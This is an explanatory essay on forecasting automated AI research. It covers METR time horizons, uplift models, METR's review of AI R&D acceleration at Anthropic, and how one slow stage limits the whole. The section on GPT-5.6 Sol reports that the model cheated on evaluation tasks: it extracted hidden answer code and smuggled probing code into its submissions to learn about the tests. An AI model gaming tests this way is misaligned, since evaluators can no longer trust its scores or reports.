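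METR had changed its tasks by 2026, and its estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), METR put the 50% horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. That much uncertainty in one horizon could double or halve a ratio calculated from it. The longer trend is steadier, with the 50% horizon doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 and the 80% horizon about every 7.5. The length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time therefore grew almost as fast as the length they complete half the time, but didn't catch up with it.

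### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By mid-2026, METR could no longer reliably measure the best models' time horizons. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) also cheated more often than any other public model METR tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face.

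METR (2026) therefore calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The interval for the estimate that leaves out cheating attempts is so wide because leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule would shift a forecast date by about a year and a half.

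Counting cheating as failure is the better choice for forecasting automated research. Finding the expected answer in a hidden file takes skill, but that skill doesn't help with an open research question, which has no such file. Scores under this rule may still underestimate Sol's ability, because it might have been able to complete the same tasks without cheating.

METR didn't publish an 80% horizon for Sol, so its ratio is unknown.

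### From time horizons to uplift

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced both of its earlier forecasting methods. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did, in significant part because it assumed less help from AI before that point. It predicts when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

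By August, the group preferred to forecast from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that no one knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasting from uplift also avoids extrapolating from benchmark tasks to real ones, because uplift measures AI's effect on work people are actually doing.

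Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The forecast's weak point is its starting value. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the forecast date to spring 2029. Employees can overestimate how much time AI saves them, although a constant bias would affect the starting value more than the doubling time.

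### Faster progress at Anthropic

The largest change in forecasts came in November 2026, after METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

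The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

There are several reasons to be cautious about claims of a faster trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that results from released models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos rather than a faster trend. The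 case for a faster trend therefore depends partly on unreleased models.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

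Anthropic's researchers told METR that they made progress mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous AI contributions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Research can therefore speed up a great deal while end-to-end scores remain modest, because people take over at the stages where agents fail.

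### The forecast of 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

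All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, because it includes research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. They used several methods:

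| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

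Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The February 2027 date also depends on when the acceleration began. Fitting the model to an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November moves the date later, because it implies slower growth between those two months than the model otherwise assumes.

According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the report moved Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Thezvi puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Since Lifland's forecast moved about three years because of one report, it could move back if the acceleration turns out to be temporary or specific to one company.

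### Why forecasts could be too slow

Low end-to-end scores can be misleading if agents are improving steadily. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon doubles every four months, and a research project would take a skilled person 40 hours. The table shows the agent's chance of completing the project under the half-life model. The last column instead uses METR's usual curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, with the ratio of 0.09 measured for Opus 4.5.

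| Month | 50% horizon | Half-life model | Curve with Opus 4.5's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 6% | 31% |
| 4 | 20 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 8 | 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 80 hours | 71% | 60% |
| 16 | 160 hours | 84% | 69% |

Under the half-life model, success on the project rises from 6% to 71% in a year, although the agent improves at a constant pace. A forecaster who had seen only scores near zero would probably expect automated research much too late. With Opus 4.5's ratio, success rises only from 31% to 60% over the same year. The rise is gentler because success depends less on the task's length and more on whether the agent can do that kind of task.

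The ratio of an agent's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon also affects how long reliable automation takes. For an 80% chance of completing the 40-hour project, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 124 hours under the half-life model, or about 430 hours with Opus 4.5's ratio. The difference is nearly two doublings. If horizons keep growing at the current rate and real projects resemble METR's tasks, poor reliability on short tasks would therefore delay automation by about seven months.

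A forecast that extends the exponential trend in time horizons already includes this late rise in success on long projects, without assuming that the doublings speed up. The rise is a reason not to extrapolate end-to-end scores in a straight line, but it does not by itself support dates earlier than the horizon trend implies.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast the 50% horizon for the end of 2026, and by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low. Epoch AI found that forecasters had overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best score was 72% when they made their forecasts. Their median prediction for the end of 2025 was 88%, partly because scores often rise fast in the middle of an S-shaped curve, but the actual result was 81%.

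### Why forecasts could be too fast

Benchmarks may exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary research work. Naam compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. On real tasks, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The AI 2027 scenario's projection was more than 100 times as long.

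Part of the difference may come from how each source measures a task's length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates reflect their own experts' speed, correcting for this could reduce the factor of 33 to about three.

Even the full factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the factor stayed constant, milestones would arrive that much later than forecast, but the forecasts would otherwise be right. Naam's more serious objection is that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. A few months of data are weak evidence of a lasting difference in growth rates, particularly as employees may give better agents harder tasks, which would hold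 down the measured success rate. But if the real-task horizon keeps growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay will lengthen every year.

Easy verification is a likely reason for the difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes large gains on software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. There is no similarly quick way to check whether a research question was a good choice.

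There is some evidence on research taste, however. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) matched expert humans at research taste on the organisation's verifiable tasks. This is evidence that taste isn't a skill only people have. But agents usually do best on verifiable tasks, so the result may not extend to open questions like those in the two rejected papers.

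### How one slow stage limits the whole

Suppose that people need 20% of a project's time to choose the question and judge the results, and that AI makes the other 80% of the work s times as fast. The overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

If AI does its 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI works 30 times as fast, which is the speed of the superhuman coder, the project goes 4.4 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20% would take as long as before, so the project could never go more than five times as fast.

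Running many projects at once doesn't remove the limit if each still needs as much human attention, because the same team could handle only five times as many projects. A company could raise the limit by hiring more people for the slow stage or by making that stage quicker. Halving the stage to 10% of the original time would raise the limit from five times to ten. Agents might also run so many experiments that people could choose them less carefully, but computing power would then become a tighter constraint.

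Checking AI's work can become a slow stage. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that they could not review results as fast as their agents produced them. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If AI cuts a ten-hour job to two hours, spending a quarter of the eight saved hours on checking brings the total to four hours, so the job is 2.5 times as fast instead of five.

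The 2025 forecast already allowed for limits of this kind. In it, a superhuman coder would work 30 times as fast as the best engineer, but Lifland estimated that it would make algorithmic progress only 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times.

The limit applies only while people keep doing the slow stage. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher assume that AI will take over that stage too, so they depend on AI's research taste improving quickly. Forecasts of a twofold or threefold speed-up don't, because automating 80% of the work is enough, even if agents can't complete a single project alone.

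### Different dates for different milestones

Some forecasts that seem to contradict each other are about different milestones.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland, revised benchmarks-and-gaps model | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI (a target, not a forecast) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| February 2026 | METR, simpler model | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
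| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

METR's simpler model doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it can't represent a period in which agents write nearly all the code while people still choose the experiments. The 2026 benchmark results suggest roughly that situation.

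OpenAI announced its target in October 2025 and repeated it in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*. In the post, OpenAI claimed to have reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, so the step from intern to researcher includes the stages that benchmarks cover least. OpenAI has given itself 18 months for that step. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or attract investors.

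The Forecasting Research Institute's much later date comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 for its arrival and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate machine learning research well before it met that standard in law, teaching and management, so the panel's date doesn't directly contradict a forecast of automated AI research in the late 2020s. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
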